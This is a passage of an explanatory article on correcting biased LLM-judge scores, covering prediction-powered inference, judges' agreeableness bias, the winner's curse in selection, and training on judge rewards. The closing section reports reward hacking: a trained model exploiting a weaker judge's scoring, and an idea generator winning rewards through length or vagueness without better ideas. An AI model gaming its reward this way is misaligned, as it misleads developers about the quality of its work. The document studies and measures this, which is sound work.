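corrected mean = judge's mean over all outputs − mean gap on the sample
```

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 ideas an average score of 4.1. A human panel also scores 100 of them, and on those the judge's scores are 0.9 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in the differences. The corrected mean is 4.1 − 0.9 = 3.2. Its standard error is about 1.2/√100 = 0.12, because the judge's average over 1,000 ideas adds very little uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from about 3.0 to 3.4. The corrected mean estimates what the panel would have given all 1,000 ideas, so it includes any strictness in the panel's scoring.

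Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for judges that accept or reject outputs. The paper shows that the corrected estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because the sample measures the judge's error directly. But the sample has to represent the rest of the ideas. If people rate only the 100 ideas the judge scored highest, or ideas from an earlier version of the generator, the judge's error may be different on the ideas they didn't rate, and more ratings of the same kind won't fix that.

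The correction can also be less precise than ignoring the judge. If the human scores in the example have a standard deviation of 1.0, their own average has a standard error of 0.10, which beats 0.12. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by choosing how much weight the judge gets:

```
estimate = human mean on the sample
           + λ × (judge's mean over the other outputs − judge's mean on the sample)
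```

With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's scores, and with λ close to 1 it is the simple correction. The best λ is larger when the judge's scores follow the human scores closely. If humans score 100 of 1,000 ideas and the judge's scores correlate with theirs at 0.59, as GPT-6 Astra's did in *InsightPro*, we calculate that the estimate with the best λ is as precise as one from about 146 human ratings alone. At 0.35, the highest correlation that Bao and colleagues found, it is as precise as one from about 112.

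*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). It also says to tune the judge's prompt on separate data, because otherwise the prompt may fit the human-scored sample better than the rest, which would make the correction too small.

Collecting more judge scores can't replace collecting human ones. A common shortcut is to fit a statistical model to a judge's pairwise choices, with a term for length or detail, and subtract that term. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the choices contain no information about how large the term should be. If a judge prefers detailed ideas, those ideas may be better, or the judge may give a bonus for detail, and both explanations fit every comparison equally well. In 48 sets of real comparisons,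 the fit was identical whatever bonus the researchers assumed, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Extra data can settle the question, either trusted human labels or plain and elaborate versions of the same content. Comparing the judge's scores for the two versions isolates its reaction to the wording, assuming the elaboration leaves the quality unchanged.

### Fourteen models and 366 faulty programs

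The most detailed test of such corrections concerns accept-or-reject verdicts. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the AICET study, in which 14 models wrote and judged feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs from high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid, depending on the model. Labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

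Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the researchers call agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy still looked high.

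This bias isn't a constant shift, even if the judge treats every generator alike:

```
share accepted = (share valid × acceptance rate for valid outputs)
                 + (share invalid × acceptance rate for invalid outputs)
```

If a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, a generator whose feedback is 95% valid gets 95% approval, and one whose feedback is 50% valid gets 85.5%. The judge ranks them correctly but shrinks a 45-point lead to 9.5 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the general pattern, in which an imperfect judge overrates poor systems and underrates very good ones. They recommend calculating the share of valid outputs from the share accepted, using the two acceptance rates estimated from human-labelled examples. For this judge, the calculation divides by 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21, so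 a one-point error in the share accepted becomes an error of almost five points in the estimated share of valid outputs.

Jain and colleagues compared several ways of estimating how much of each generator's feedback was valid. The errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Maximum error |
| --- | --- |
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing unreadable replies | 4.8 |
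| Veto by any four judges, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five human-annotated sets | 1.2 |

The largest single error was an underestimate, so agreeableness didn't cause it. People found 92.8% of one generator's feedback valid, but one judge's verdicts implied 75.2%. The majority vote had a different problem as well, because the program couldn't match 9.7% of the judges' replies to the feedback, and the voting rule treated feedback as invalid unless most judges had called it valid. Repairs cut the unmatched share to 3.5% and the maximum error to 4.8.

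Jain and colleagues got better estimates by letting any four judges veto an item, although they needed the human labels to find that four was the best number. The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, but the estimates were close because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, the veto wrongly accepts about 5% of all items and wrongly rejects about 4%. It would therefore be useful for reporting a generator's average quality but poor at screening individual items.

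The regression estimates each generator's share of valid feedback and each judge's rates of accepting valid feedback and catching invalid feedback. It fits these 42 unknowns to the 196 approval rates (14 judges times 14 generators) while staying close to the human results where they exist. With one annotated set, it matched the best voting scheme, and with five, its error fell to 1.2.

That last figure looks a little better than it is. Using five of the six labelled sets leaves only one generator for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The generators were also very similar. Without any judge, predicting each one's share of valid feedback from the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average.

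The method may work less well for novelty. Experts can check whether feedback on a program is correct, but they often disagree about whether an idea is new, and the regression would count some of that disagreement as judge error. Jain and colleagues leave such subjective tasks to future work. Novelty is also a matter of degree, so the model would need error rates for each point on the scale.

A bigger obstacle is the regression's main assumption that each judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which excludes bias that depends on the generator. In Liu and colleagues' physics study, both judges overrated the feasibility of ChatGPT's plans by more than a point and scored Claude's about right. A correction fitted on either model's plans would have been wrong for the other's. The agreeableness does seem to extend beyond code, since the judges in *SoundnessBench* approved most of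 the weak research proposals.

### When a correction stops working

A correction applies to only one combination of judge, prompt and method. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a correction can fail when it is used on another method. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

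| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate PPI++ correction for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse because the judges were much poorer at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting each model's scores separately restored the right order but overstated the lead. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's error rates can carry over to new outputs with a different mix of good and bad ones. That holds if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct, but here it also depended on which model wrote the answer.

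*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes checking an old correction on a small sample from each new method. The paper's correction for one chatbot also worked for a copy of it, a larger model and a version with a different prompt, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful version by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, so the study doesn't show how well corrections towards human scores carry over to new methods.

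The check is informative only if it includes enough ideas. With 30 ideas and a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval extends 0.43 points either way, so a new method could have a leftover bias of 0.4 and still pass.

A correction can also become obsolete when the examples in the judge's prompt change. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples. A surplus of "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal surplus of "no" examples left the judge close to the human consensus. A new version of a judge also needs a new correction, because Sunkavalli measured a 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

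### Choosing ideas by their scores

The correction from a random sample is too small for the ideas that a judge ranks highest, because high scores are partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it, here without a term for errors common to all candidates:

```
excess in the top score = (1 − reliability) × SD × κ
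```

The best-scoring of 50 ideas typically scores about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point and the scores have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of their variance reflects real differences between ideas. The top idea then scores about 2.25 points above average but is only about 1.1 points better. Subtracting the judge's general shift from every score doesn't remove the other 1.1 points of overestimate.

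Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes the part of its inflated score that comes from random noise. In the simulations reported in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), scoring the best candidate on the same data used to select it inflated the result by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and 4.0 points with 50. Using separate data kept the bias within 0.4 points. But if a judge gives an idea a high score because of its wording, it will probably do so again on fresh data, so a team should have people score the chosen ideas.

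A bias that depends on an idea's source also changes which ideas the judge chooses. Suppose two methods supply equally many ideas of equal quality, and the judge adds half a standard deviation to one method's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, that method will supply about 71% of the top tenth and 78% of the top fiftieth, so even a small bias matters more as selection gets stricter.

A judge can be poor at selection even without such a bias. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but its choices captured only 21% of the improvement of perfect selection over random choice. Much of the correlation came from differences in answer quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same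 prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two thirds of answer pairs had tied scores. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%.

### Training on a biased score

Developers also use judge scores as the reward when they train a model. *IdeaReward* (2026), for example, introduces a scoring model for research ideas, meant to help filter and improve them. A constant shift does no harm here, because it raises the reward for every output equally. But if the judge rewards some feature more than people do, training will produce more of that feature, and the bias will grow as the model changes.

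In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in medical answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-4o-mini's scores and regularly had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, score the same answers. Both scores rose at first. Claude's then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. A fixed leniency in either judge can't explain the widening gap. Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the trained model's answers had also become more uniform and template-like, which is consistent with it exploiting the scoring.

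Hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step reduced the problem. On science questions, Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when about half of the criteria were hidden at each step, compared with 21.5 points when training used the full rubric.

Judges of research ideas can be exploited in the same way. *Debate as Reward* reports trying more than fifty prompts for the judge that rewarded its idea generator. The generator repeatedly earned rewards without producing better ideas, for example by writing at excessive length or staying vague, and some rewarded outputs contained no real idea. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 15% of the ideas that a simple version of the judge rewarded didn't deserve the reward. The final version, in which two copies of a model debate each idea and a third copy decides, made no such errors on those examples. However, its task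 was easier than judging novelty, because it only had to decide whether an idea matched the one in a published paper.
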